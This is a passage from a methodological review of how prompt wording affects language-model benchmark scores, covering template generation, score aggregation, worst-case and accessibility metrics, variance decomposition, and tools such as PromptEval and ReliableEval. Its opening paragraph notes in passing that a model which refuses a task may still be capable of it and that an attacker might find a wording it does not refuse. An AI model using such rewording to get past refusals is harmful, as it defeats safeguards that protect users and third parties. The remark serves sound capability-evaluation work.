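Wording is only part of elicitation. Millière and Rathkopf cite evidence that models do better on difficult mathematics and science questions with more reasoning tokens, so a model that fails with few tokens may succeed with more. Access to tools can make a similar difference. Refusals need separate treatment. A model that refuses a task, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with Golikov and colleagues' scrambled problems, may still be able to do it, and an attacker might find a wording that it does not refuse.

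The objection from Zhong and colleagues' experiment still applies when an expert writes a prompt that names the faulty part of a program. The model's success then shows what it can do with an expert's help, and an attacker without that knowledge might fail. Giving the same prompt to a much weaker model is a useful check. If that model also succeeds, the prompt probably accounts for much of the success.

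Perez and colleagues' advice to report every prompt considered is especially valuable for these tests. A reported failure means little unless readers can see how hard the evaluators tried to make the model succeed, including which prompts and tools they used, how much reasoning they allowed and how often the model refused.

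## Choosing the prompts and combining their scores

To test a model with several prompts, an evaluator has to choose a set of templates and decide how to combine their scores into a result. Either choice can change which model ranks higher.

### Where templates come from

People can write the templates, as the contributors to the Public Pool of Prompts did. This takes time, so handwritten sets often have only about ten templates per task.

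A language model can produce hundreds from one seed template. Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo do this in three ways. The simplest was to ask for a rephrasing of the benchmark's own template. Another was to ask the model to describe the task first and then write templates for it. The last split the work into three requests: one for a task description, one for an instruction based on sample inputs and outputs, and one to turn the instruction and samples into a template. A person then checked every result:

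| Method | Valid templates, LMentry | Valid templates, BIG-bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the seed | 88.5% | 85.4% |
| Describe the task, then write | 96.0% | 81.3% |
| Three separate requests | 78.8% | 85.9% |
| All | 90.0% | 84.5% |

A second person checked 375 of the templates and agreed with the first on 95% of the LMentry templates and 92% of the BIG-bench Hard ones. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was 0.77 for LMentry but only 0.49 for BIG-bench Hard, so the checkers often disagreed about which BIG-bench Hard templates were invalid.

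Leaving the invalid templates in hardly changed the model rankings. The average rank correlation between rankings with and without them was between 0.95 and 0.99, after Mizrahi and colleagues set aside one task whose scoring program seemed to contain an error. They suggest that checking templates by hand may be unnecessary. Skipping the check is reasonable when ranking many models with a couple of hundred templates. It is riskier with ten, because one bad template has much more influence, and reading all ten takes only a few minutes. It is also riskier when the scores themselves matter, because an invalid template can lower every model's score without changing their order.

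A program can also vary each part of a prompt separately. *PromptSuite* (Habba, Dahan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that divides a prompt into the instruction, the format, any solved examples and the item's own text. A language model paraphrases the instruction, while fixed rules change spacing, punctuation and capitals or add typing errors. Three paraphrases and three formats give nine prompts per item. Each additional varied part multiplies the number of combinations, so the program can select a random sample of them.

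Varying one part of the prompt at a time shows which parts affect accuracy. Format had almost no effect on GPT-4o mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond but a clearer effect on a reading comprehension test. When Habba and colleagues varied several parts together, including the solved examples, the model's GPQA accuracy ranged from 20% to 50%. They used only 50 questions and up to 25 variations, so much of that range could be chance. If a model has a 35% chance of answering each question correctly, the best and worst of 25 independent scores on 50 questions will typically be about 26 percentage points apart.

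### What counts as the same task

Two annotators checked 100 of PromptSuite's paraphrases and found that 96% kept the original meaning. One that didn't replaced "sentiment" with "emotional tone" in an instruction for classifying reviews. A review that calls a tragic film superb has a positive sentiment but could have a sad tone, so the correct answer might change. Two templates present the same task only if every item's reference answer is correct for both and both require the same kind of reply.

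Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, automated this check for reworded questions. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote each question using hints about structure, such as reordering the clauses, or tone, such as sounding casual. The researchers discarded versions that shared more than 80% of their words with the original. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether the two versions had the same meaning and the same answer. To pass the last check, a small natural language inference model had to classify each version as entailing the other. People judged 1,072 pairs from three of the benchmarks and agreed with the automatic decision on 97% to 98% of them.

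Strict filters also remove useful variation. The overlap rule would discard either "Write a word that excludes the letter" or "Write a word that lacks the letter", because they share seven of their eight words, counting the letter itself. Yet this one-word change produced some of the largest effects that Mizrahi and colleagues found. The judges may also reject odd wordings that a real user might write.

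Even if every template is equivalent, the evaluator must still decide whose wordings the set should represent. Suppose a model scores 80% with templates that use one verb and 20% with templates that use another. If 90 of 100 templates use the first verb, the average is 74%. If the verbs are equally common, it is 50%. Both averages are correct for their own set, and the evaluator needs information about how people write requests to tell which is closer to what users will get. Machine-written paraphrases mostly reflect the phrasing that the model used to write them tends to produce. Faghih and colleagues acknowledge that their versions approximate real users' wordings but are not a sample of them, and they suggest weighting each version by how often people use it.

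When comparing models, it is more important that the prompt set favours none of them than that it matches real requests exactly. Paraphrases written by a model may suit other models from the same developer, so it is safer to combine templates from several sources.

### Turning many scores into one

Suppose a model scores 40%, 62%, 65%, 66% and 68% with five templates. An evaluator could summarize these results in several ways:

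| Summary | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 65% | The result with a typical template |
| Interquartile range | 4 points | The width of the middle half of the scores |
| Mean (AvgP) | 60.2% | The expected result with a template picked at random |
| Maximum (MaxP) | 68% | The result with the best template |
| Minimum | 40% | The result with the worst template |
| Combined performance score (CPS) | 0.63 | A mixture of the maximum and the mean |

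The median and interquartile range, which T0's developers reported, would not change if the worst template scored 10% instead of 40%. This is useful if the low score comes from a scoring error, but it hides a real failure if users write requests worded like that template. The mean counts the failure in proportion to how common it is, so it is a better estimate of the performance users will get.

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. They recommend the maximum for someone building a product around one fixed template, and the mean for a developer presenting a new model. For someone choosing a model for a platform with many different tasks, they propose the CPS:

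CPS = MaxP × (1 − (MaxP − AvgP))

The part in the outer brackets is 1 when every template does equally well, and it shrinks as the best template pulls away from the average. On the LMentry task about rhymes, Falcon-Instruct 7B and Vicuna 13B had the highest maximum of the 16 open models. The table compares them with an invented model that is steadier:

| Model | MaxP | AvgP | 1 − (MaxP − AvgP) | CPS |
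|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Instruct 7B | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Invented steadier model | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

Falcon scores 14 points higher than the steadier model on the maximum but 38 points lower on the mean. Falcon is therefore the better choice for a company that can test templates on labelled items, while the steadier model is better for one whose customers write their own requests. Across the LMentry tasks, models built on LLaMA also tended to have lower means than models built on Google's T5, though their maximum scores were similar.

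Falcon's mean is also far below the 50% expected from guessing between two words, so the scoring program probably rejected many of its answers. Evaluators should check for such errors before combining scores.

A higher maximum can lower the CPS. A model with Falcon's mean of 0.17 but a lower maximum of 0.585 would get a CPS of 0.34, slightly more than Falcon's 0.32. The formula penalizes any gap between the best template's score and the average, and above a certain point this penalty outweighs the gain from a higher maximum. Reporting the maximum and the mean separately avoids the problem and adds only one more number.

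### Confirming the maximum on new items

The highest score among several templates tends to overestimate that template's true accuracy. Suppose ten templates all have a true accuracy of 60% and an evaluator tests each on 100 items. Each score then has a standard error of about 4.9 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would average about 67.5%, but the template with that score would average about 60% on new items. Templates are usually tested on the same items, so their errors are partly correlated and the overestimate is smaller.

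*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls this the winner's curse and notes that it occurs even though the model never trains on the items. The guide recommends splitting the labelled items into three parts: 10% to 20% for developing prompts, 40% to 60% for choosing between the finished candidates, and 20% to 30% reserved for measuring the winner.

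Mizrahi and colleagues also advise checking the best template on new items, but their own search for the best templates for OpenAI's models did not fully do this. They tried every template on ten items, the best 100 on ten more, and the best ten on all the remaining items, then reported the top template's score. They chose and scored the top template on the same items in the last step, so the scores above 90% for text-davinci-002 are probably a little too high.

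*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The researchers used two programs to search for good prompts for 11 open models, then scored the shortlisted prompts on separate questions. On average, the best prompt scored 1.0 to 3.1 points above the researchers' reference value, depending on the subject and the search program.

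That gap overstates the error. The reference value is a weighted average over the shortlist, in which a prompt with 40% accuracy has only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 30%, so part of the gap is the best prompt's real lead over the others. Zhang and colleagues also tested a method that gives a closer estimate. It chooses the best prompt on half the questions, scores it on the other half and averages over ten random splits. The resulting scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when the best prompt was chosen and scored on all the questions. An error of that size matters when two models have close scores, and it grows with the number of prompts.

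Reporting the mean or median score across a set of templates fixed in advance avoids this problem, because the scores do not affect which templates are chosen.

### Worst cases for each question

The minimum can mean the score of the worst template or an average over each question's worst result. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, used the second definition. They took open-ended user requests, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and corrected these by hand. GPT-4 Turbo compared every reply with one of its own, and the score is the estimated chance that the tested model's reply was better. For each request, the researchers recorded the worst, average and best score over the 11 wordings, and then averaged over all requests:

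| Model | Original wording | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 32.2% | 9.4% | 29.2% | 54.9% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 29.6% | 8.7% | 31.0% | 62.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 17.5% | 5.4% | 20.0% | 39.9% |

Llama 2 70B scores highest with the original wording and in the worst case, while the much smaller Gemma scores highest on average and in the best case.

Llama 2's score of 9.4% comes from taking the worst wording of each request. That wording differed from one request to the next, so no single style of request produced the score. Sadrieh draws the same distinction between local and global gaps. A model can fail every question under at least one wording even if no single template scores far below the others.

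The worst and best scores both depend on the number of wordings. With two wordings per request, Llama 2's worst and best scores would have averaged 21.0% and 37.3%, and with five, 14.0% and 47.6%. Its average score stays at 29.2% regardless of the number of wordings. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only between tests that use the same number of wordings.

Cao and colleagues found no way to identify a model's worst wording without running all of them. Hardly any wording was the worst for all seven models. Perplexity did not predict which wordings would do badly, although it had predicted accuracy on several of Gonen and colleagues' tasks. When the researchers asked four of the models which of two wordings would get a better reply from them, the models were right 50% to 53% of the time.

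### Accessibility profiles

A worst-case score treats a question that fails with one wording out of ten the same as one that fails with all ten. Faghih and colleagues keep this information by computing a success rate for each question, which they call its accessibility:

A = wordings answered correctly ÷ wordings tested

A question is reliable if A is 1, absent if A is 0 and brittle if A is anything in between. A model's accessibility profile is the distribution of A over all the questions, and the average of A is the usual mean score. Two further summaries describe what happens when a user asks the same question in k different wordings:

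Access@k = average over questions of 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ

Reliable@k = average over questions of Aᵏ

When a question is asked with k wordings, Access@k is the chance that at least one answer is correct, and Reliable@k is the chance that all of them are. Suppose one model answers the same 6 out of 10 questions correctly with every wording and always gets the other 4 wrong, while another model answers every question correctly with 60% of the wordings. Both have a mean accuracy of 60%. With five wordings, the first model scores 60% on both measures. The second has an Access@5 of 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%, and a Reliable@5 of 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

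The second model is better for someone who can easily check answers, for example by running a program's tests, and try again, while the first is better if errors are likely to go unnoticed. Lucky guesses also raise Access@k.

Faghih and colleagues tested 18 to 21 models per benchmark, with a median of seven to ten wordings per question. They kept the instructions and scoring fixed and reworded only the questions, so the results describe sensitivity to users' phrasing rather than to an evaluator's template. These are medians over the models:

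| Benchmark | Correct with the original wording | Correct with every wording | Correct with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% |
| BFCL (calling software tools) | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% |
| MMLU | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% |
| SimpleQA | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% |

Some questions appear brittle because of random variation. When four models repeated the whole GSM8K test with identical wordings and settings, the success rate changed for 5.5% to 11.6% of the questions. But rewording had a larger effect than repetition in 11 of 12 comparisons that allowed random sampling. On TruthfulQA, two answers from Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different.

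Among 118 pairs of models whose mean success rates were within two points, Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the models in opposite orders 53% of the time. Such reversals are partly expected when means are close. For k = 2, the two measures add up to twice the mean, so if two models have equal means, the one that leads on one measure must trail on the other. The size of the gaps is more informative, and both gaps exceeded two points in only 11 pairs. In the largest case, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same mean on MMLU, but Llama 3 was 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5.

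Reasoning doesn't always make a model more consistent across prompt wordings. When Faghih and colleagues turned on reasoning in six Qwen3 models, average accuracy on MMLU fell by 3.0 points, and the share of questions answered correctly with every wording fell by 10.9 points. On GSM8K, the same change raised accuracy by 3.3 points and the share answered correctly with every wording by 7.8 points.

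### Averaging scores and pooling answers

All these summaries use separately graded answers. An evaluator can instead pool a model's answers to each item into a single answer and grade that. Suppose a model gets two of three items right with each of three templates, and misses a different item each time. The average score is 67%, but a majority vote gets all three items right. If the model gets only one item right with each template, a different one each time, and the wrong answers to each item agree, the average is 33% and a majority vote gets none right.

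The average score across prompts estimates the performance a person can expect from one prompt. A pooled score measures a system that runs several prompts for every item, so pooling can improve the system without improving that estimate.

An early example is OpenAI's CLIP. It turns an image and a caption for each category into lists of numbers, and it picks the category whose list is closest to the image's. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper on CLIP, describes averaging the lists from 80 captions for each category:

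category = (caption₁ + caption₂ + … + caption₈₀) ÷ 80

This raised accuracy on ImageNet by 3.5% over the single caption "A photo of a" followed by the category's name. The averaging is done once per category, so classifying an image afterwards takes no more computing than with one caption. The gain is smaller for another version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, whose accuracy rises from 66.92% to 68.57% according to *Cluster-Aware Prompt Ensemble Learning for Few-Shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2025). Some of the captions differ in meaning, such as "A photo of a big" and "A photo of a small". These differences can help a pooled answer by covering more kinds of image, but they would make the captions unsuitable for measuring prompt sensitivity.

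For language models, Arora, Narayan and colleagues (2022), in *Ask Me Anything*, compared two kinds of vote over ten templates from the Public Pool of Prompts, using the 3-billion-parameter version of T0:

| Test | Average score | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB (inference) | 45.4% | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| RTE (inference) | 64.6% | 60.6% | 69.7% |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 65.1% | 68.3% | 69.2% |
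| WiC (word meaning) | 50.7% | 50.5% | 50.8% |

Over the four tests, the majority vote scored 3.6 points above the average score, but all of that gain came from CB, and it did slightly worse on the other three tests together. The average scores come from T0's developers, whose templates may not have been exactly the same ten, so small differences in the table mean little.

A majority vote works best when templates are more often right than wrong and make different mistakes. Arora and colleagues checked the second condition with another model, GPT-J, on three tests. They divided the number of items that two templates both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. For two templates with 60% accuracy and independent errors, this ratio would be 0.16 ÷ 0.64, or 0.25. The measured average was 0.40, so the templates often got the same items wrong. When that happens, several similar templates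 can outvote a better one.

The weighted vote is meant to correct for this without using labels. It estimates each template's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others, and gives less weight to agreement between templates that tend to make the same mistakes. If errors were independent on a yes-or-no question, a template with 90% accuracy should outvote two with 60% each. The method can still go wrong if most templates share a mistake it does not detect.

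Cao and colleagues pooled the prompts earlier, averaging the next-token probabilities from all 11 wordings as the model wrote its reply. Llama 2 70B's worst-case score rose from 9.4% to 31.4%. Most of that rise follows from the method, because all 11 wordings now lead to the same reply, making the worst, average and best scores equal. Compared with the previous average across wordings, 29.2%, which is a fairer baseline, the gain was 2.2 points. For the 13-billion-parameter version, pooling lowered the average from 24.0% to 17.3%.

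If an evaluator pools one model's answers across several prompts but uses a single prompt for another model, the first model gets an advantage unrelated to its training. The comparison is fair only if the evaluator pools answers for both models or for neither.

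## How many prompts are needed and how uncertain the result is

An average score over ten templates would change slightly with ten other templates or with other items. Evaluators who report a margin of error usually account only for the choice of items. More items give a better estimate of performance on items of the same kind, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* explains that they do not show that the score carries over to items with different wording.

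### Why more items are not enough

When an evaluator runs N items with each of V templates, the uncertainty of the average score has three parts:

variance of the average = item variance ÷ N + template variance ÷ V + interaction variance ÷ (N × V)

The item variance reflects how much the items differ in difficulty for the model, and the template variance reflects how much the templates differ in average score. The interaction variance covers what neither explains, such as an easy item that the model gets wrong with an otherwise good template. If the model answers each prompt only once, the interaction variance also includes random variation between runs.

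With a single template, V is 1 and the template variance stays at full size however many items the evaluator adds. Suppose a model gets about 70% of items right, so that a single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Of this, let 0.12 come from the items, 0.09 from the interaction and only 0.0009 from the templates, which means that template scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. For 1,000 items and one template,

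0.12 ÷ 1,000 + 0.0009 ÷ 1 + 0.09 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00111

and the standard error, the square root of this, is 3.3 points. For ten templates,

0.12 ÷ 1,000 + 0.0009 ÷ 10 + 0.09 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000219

and the standard error is 1.5 points. Other combinations give these results:

| Items | Templates | Answers needed | Standard error | Share of the variance due to templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.5 points | 30% |
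| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.3 points | 81% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 3.0 points | 98% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.7 points | 7% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1.5 points | 41% |

The usual formula for a standard error doesn't account for differences between templates. For 1,000 answers it gives √(0.21 ÷ 1,000), or 1.4 points, and a 95% interval of about ±2.8 points. That interval would contain the model's true average over templates only about 61% of the time. With 10,000 items it would shrink to ±0.9 points and contain the true average 23% of the time, so adding items makes the reported margin more misleading. The narrow interval is still correct as a measure of how the model does with that one template.

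### How many templates

The template part of the standard error is the standard deviation between templates divided by √V. To bring it down to a chosen size, an evaluator therefore needs

V = (standard deviation between templates ÷ acceptable error)²

If the acceptable error is one point, an evaluation needs nine templates when the standard deviation is 3 points and 64 when it is 8 points. Hua and colleagues found a standard deviation of 28 points for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge with rank classification, which would need 784 templates. With an LLM judge, they found half a point, so one template would be enough. Better scoring helped far more in that case than extra templates would have, because extra templates would only have given a precise average of partly wrong scores.

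When two models are compared on the same templates, any effect that a template has on both of them cancels out, but effects on only one model are common and do not cancel. The number of templates needed therefore depends on how much the gap between the models' scores varies from template to template, which can be more or less than the variation in either score.

### Total evaluation error

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, extends the formula to other choices in a test and calls the result total evaluation error. The full version includes repeated runs of the same prompt, the judge model, and the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of tokens. With R runs per prompt, random variation between runs becomes a separate term:

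run-to-run variance ÷ (N × V × R)

Repeating a prompt shrinks only this term. Messing treats items, templates and runs as samples from larger populations, so their effects average out as the evaluator adds more. The temperature and the judge are fixed choices, and Messing advises evaluators to report how much the result depends on them.

An evaluator can estimate the variances in a small pilot study before paying for the full test:

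1. Run at least 30 items with three or more templates, five times each. This takes 450 answers.
2. Fit a mixed model, a standard statistical method that estimates how much of the variation comes from items, templates, their interaction and repeated runs.
3. Put these estimates into the formula with different values of N, V and R, and compare the standard errors with the costs.
4. Run the best affordable design on the full test and compute the margin of error from the same estimates.

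A pilot with two templates and three runs takes 180 answers and costs less than a dollar, but Messing intends it only to show which source of variation is largest.

In simulations, pilots with three templates overestimated or underestimated the effect of prompts by less than 4% on average, but a single pilot can be much further off. If template scores follow a normal distribution and three templates have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 1 to 12.6 points. With ten templates and the same standard deviation, it runs from 1.4 to 3.7. So three templates can show that prompt wording has a large effect, but can't rule one out. Messing found that 95% intervals based on so few templates contained the true value only 80% to 90% of the time, and recommends correcting them by simulating new data from the fitted model.

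On MMLU, wording made little difference. Four prompt variants gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and the prompt terms made up 2.7% of the variance of the mean. Including one malformed template raised this share to 70%, so it is worth checking the templates before calculating any results.

The 2.7% also depends on the size of the test. The full MMLU has about 14,000 questions, 70 times as many as the 200 Messing used. On the full test, the other variance terms would be 70 times smaller, but the differences between the templates' averages would remain. If those differences accounted for the whole 2.7%, their share would rise to about 66%. The error in points would still be small, because the four scores were within 1.4 points of each other. A standard error in points is therefore more informative than a percentage of the variance.

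Messing also simulated different ways of using the same budget on the 200 questions. Once a test included all 200, more runs with the same template stopped improving the estimate, but more templates still improved it. The best design had about half the error of the usual one, which uses a single template.

### When the judge matters more than the prompt

Messing's test of a safety benchmark, AILuminate, gave different results. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each responded to 36 requests about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm. Dropping three refusals left 141 responses. Three judge models classified each response as safe or unsafe, eight times for every combination of five wordings of the judging instruction and three temperatures. This took 50,760 calls and cost about $12.

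The judges rated 94% of the responses safe. Disagreement between judges about particular responses was the largest source of variation, accounting for 44% of it, while the wording of the instruction accounted for about 4%. Using only one judge would have increased the variance of the overall result by 106%. Doubling the number of responses would have reduced that variance by 39%, while adding five more runs per prompt would have reduced it by less than 0.1%.

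On these data, the usual 95% intervals, which don't account for the choice of judges and prompts, contained the true value 80% of the time, while Messing's intervals contained it 93% of the time. Compared with a single instruction and judge, three instructions and three judges, with one run each, cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design cost 120 times as much and cut the standard error by only another 3%.

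The experiment reworded only what the judges received, so it doesn't show how the four models would have responded to other wordings of the 36 requests, which could change how safe the models appear. A language model wrote the variants, and Messing regards the estimated effect of wording as a lower bound because people might have written more varied ones. The shares of variance also depend on the statistical method. With a method better suited to such a lopsided split between safe and unsafe, the judges' disagreement accounted for 87% of the variance instead of 44%.

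### Why Brittlebench finds a much larger share

Romanou and colleagues attribute about half of the variance in most open models' Brittlebench results to the prompt, and more than 25% for the two commercial models. On MMLU, the prompt's share was over half. Messing's 2.7% measures something different, so it doesn't contradict these figures.

Brittlebench measures whether single answers change. For each item, let p be the share of prompt versions with which the model answered correctly. Then

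prompt share = average over items of p × (1 − p) ÷ total variance of the answers

An item that the model gets right with half of the prompt versions contributes 0.25 to the average, while one that it always gets right or always gets wrong contributes 0. If rewording the prompt makes the model right on some items and wrong on others, these changes all count towards this share, even though they cancel in the average score.

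The definitions give very different percentages for the invented model with 70% accuracy. Its template variance is 0.4% of the variance of a single answer. The prompt's share is 43% under Brittlebench's definition, which adds the interaction. Templates cause 81% of the variance of the model's average score when an evaluator uses 1,000 items and one template.

Two features of Brittlebench raise its figure further. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they could not separate the effect of a change from random variation between runs, and they therefore call their estimate an upper bound. A model that gets an item right half the time with an unchanged prompt would look highly sensitive to wording. Their changes also included typing errors and padding, whereas Messing reworded the instruction and left the questions intact.

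GPQA also had a prompt share of over half, while item difficulty dominated on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models are about equally competent on MMLU and GPQA, so they now differ mainly in how robust they are to wording. This explanation is doubtful for GPQA, because unstable guesses from small open models could produce the same pattern.

The share of variance due to the prompt also depends on what the evaluator scores. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 responses per prompt. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas per response. Some of the prompts gave the model a creative persona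 or told it to avoid generic ideas, so an effect on originality was to be expected.

| Test | What varied in the prompt | Share of what | Prompt share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messing, MMLU | wording of the instruction | variance of the average score | 2.7% |
| Messing, AILuminate | wording of the judge's instruction | variance of single verdicts | about 4% |
| Romanou and colleagues, open models | typing errors, padding, additions, paraphrases | variance of single answers | about half |
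| Romanou and colleagues, commercial models | the same | the same | over 25% |
| Haase and colleagues, originality | strategies and small edits | variance of single responses | 36% |
| Haase and colleagues, number of ideas | strategies and small edits | variance of single responses | 4% |

Repeating identical prompts lets researchers separate the effect of wording from chance. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, where models chose between a sure payment and a gamble that paid 20 tokens or nothing with equal probability. They estimated the sure payment at which each model was indifferent between the two, using 50 repetitions per choice, 37 rewrites of the prompt and 31 versions with an extra sentence.

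For GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, that payment hardly changed between runs or between rewrites. Claude Opus 5 was the least stable of the four by every measure, although one sentence in the paper calls it the most stable. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens between runs, and the middle 80% of the rewrites covered a range of 0.86 tokens. Random error with a standard deviation of 0.31 in each rewrite's estimate would by itself produce a range of about 0.8, so rewording may have had little effect on Opus. The shift of 1.46 tokens between seeing all the choices together and seeing them one at a time is harder to explain by chance.

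### A random template for each item

Running every item with every template is expensive, but an evaluator can use many templates for the price of one. The items are shuffled and dealt out equally among the templates, and the model answers each item once. With 1,000 items and ten templates, each template gets 100 items. The variance of the average is then

item variance ÷ N + template variance ÷ V + interaction variance ÷ N

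For the invented model, this gives a variance of 0.00012 + 0.00009 + 0.00009 = 0.0003, or a standard error of 1.7 points. With the same number of answers (1,000), the standard error was 3.3 points with one template and 3.7 points when ten templates shared the same 100 items. Using a different template for every item would reduce it to 1.5 points. Mizrahi and colleagues used random paraphrases in this way to estimate average scores on LMentry.

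In a comparison, every model should get the same pairs of items and templates, so that none gets an easier set. The method's weakness is that it gives little information about individual templates. A score from 100 items has a standard error of more than four points, so only a very bad template would stand out, and the difference between the best and worst scores would largely reflect chance.

### PromptEval

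Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed PromptEval to estimate the scores of many templates from a small fraction of the answers. It relies on item response theory, which test designers use to compare students who answered different questions. The simplest version gives every template a value for how much it helps the model, and every item a value for its difficulty:

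P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(template value − item difficulty))

If an item has a difficulty of 0.5, a template with a value of 1.5 gives the model a 73% chance of answering correctly, and one with a value of 0.5 gives it a 50% chance. The method works as follows:

1. Pick one of the templates with the fewest answers so far, and pair it with one of the least-used items that it has not yet had. Repeat until the budget runs out.
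2. Run the chosen prompts and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Find the template values and item difficulties that best fit these results. This takes a few seconds on a laptop.
4. For each template, keep the real results, fill in the missing ones with the predicted probabilities, and average them.
5. Sort the estimated template scores to find the median and other percentiles.

Suppose a template has been tested on 20 of 100 items and 15 of the answers were correct, for a raw score of 75%. If those items were fairly easy, the model might predict 52 correct answers on the other 80. The template's estimated score is then (15 + 52) ÷ 100, or 67%.

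Maia Polo and colleagues tested budgets of 200 to 1,600 answers, shared across all the prompt templates. An MMLU subject has about 250 questions on average, so running every question with 100 templates takes about 25,000 answers. With a budget of 200, each template gets two questions, and its raw score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Raw scores therefore make the templates look far more different than they are.

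Even the simplest version of PromptEval estimated the distribution of scores much better than raw averages did. The estimates improved further when the method also used the templates' text, which let it estimate a template's score partly from results on similar templates. In most cases 200 answers were enough to estimate the median score accurately, but estimating the scores of the best and worst templates usually took more. Across 100 MMLU templates, the percentile estimates were accurate with only as many answers as two ordinary runs with one template.

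The formula assumes that a good template helps with every item, but Sadrieh found that a template's effect depends heavily on the item. PromptEval's predictions for single answers are therefore unreliable, but its template averages should be less affected because it spreads the items evenly over the templates.

Maia Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on all of MMLU with 100 templates. Llama 3 70B Instruct came first with every template when they averaged scores over the 57 subjects. Within a single subject, the spread in scores between templates averaged around 10 points for most models. Averaging over subjects removed much of this spread, so a total MMLU score needs fewer templates than a score for one subject. The researchers found no templates that consistently suited all models.

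PromptEval also works when a language model is the judge. With 100 versions of the instructions for a GPT-4o mini judge, it estimated the distribution of scores for four similar models from about 2% of the 80,500 possible verdicts. The ranking of the four models changed with 36% of the versions.

### ReliableEval

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, start from the error that an evaluator is willing to accept and work out how many prompt variations to sample:

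1. Choose a margin and a confidence level. They suggest an error of no more than one point with 90% confidence.
2. Define the set of acceptable variations, such as paraphrases, answer labels and spacing.
3. Run one reference model with a large random sample of them, for example 100, and treat its average as the true value. Then draw many smaller samples from the 100 and find the smallest size at which the average is close enough to that value.
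4. Run every model with that number of variations and report the median and the interquartile range.

The 100 runs of the reference model take the most compute, so a model that needs little compute is preferable. In the paper's tests, Llama 3.1 8B needed more variations than Llama 3.3 70B, so the number chosen using the smaller model was also enough for the larger one.

A stand-in model's scores can also vary too little across prompt variations, which would lead an evaluator to test the other models with far too few. On MMLU, the variance of the scores across variations ranged from below 0.00005 to 0.0031 among five models, which corresponds to standard deviations from less than 0.7 to about 5.6 percentage points. By the usual normal approximation, the model with the lowest variance would need only one or two variations to meet the suggested standard, while the model with the highest would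 need more than 80.

The calculation has two other weaknesses. Samples drawn from the same 100 variations overlap more as they get larger, and a sample of all 100 exactly matches the value treated as true. The method therefore underestimates the number needed when that number is close to 100. Lior and colleagues also apply the margin of 0.01 to the variance, but the largest variance they report is 0.0051, so even an estimate of zero would fall within the margin.

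ReliableEval does not depend on how answers are scored, so it can handle graded text as easily as right-or-wrong answers. It takes more computation than giving each item a random template, but it also estimates how much a model's score varies.

Finding the best prompt takes more data than estimating an average. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) compares prompt rankings from different random sets of examples. Even with 200 examples, the rank correlation for a Qwen model was 0.703, so about 15% of prompt pairs changed places between two sets. The prompt that ranked first most often typically did so in no more than 60% of cases. If the leading prompts are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one lowers accuracy only slightly, but claiming that one of them is best requires more evidence.

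### What NIST recommends and what benchmarks report

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3). Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the test contains only a sample of those questions. They recommend that evaluators say which accuracy they are estimating and disclose the assumptions behind the calculation.

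The same distinction applies to templates. If an evaluator cares only about ten particular templates, they can run all of them, and other wordings add no uncertainty to the result. To learn how a model handles requests in general, they have to treat the ten as a sample of possible wordings.

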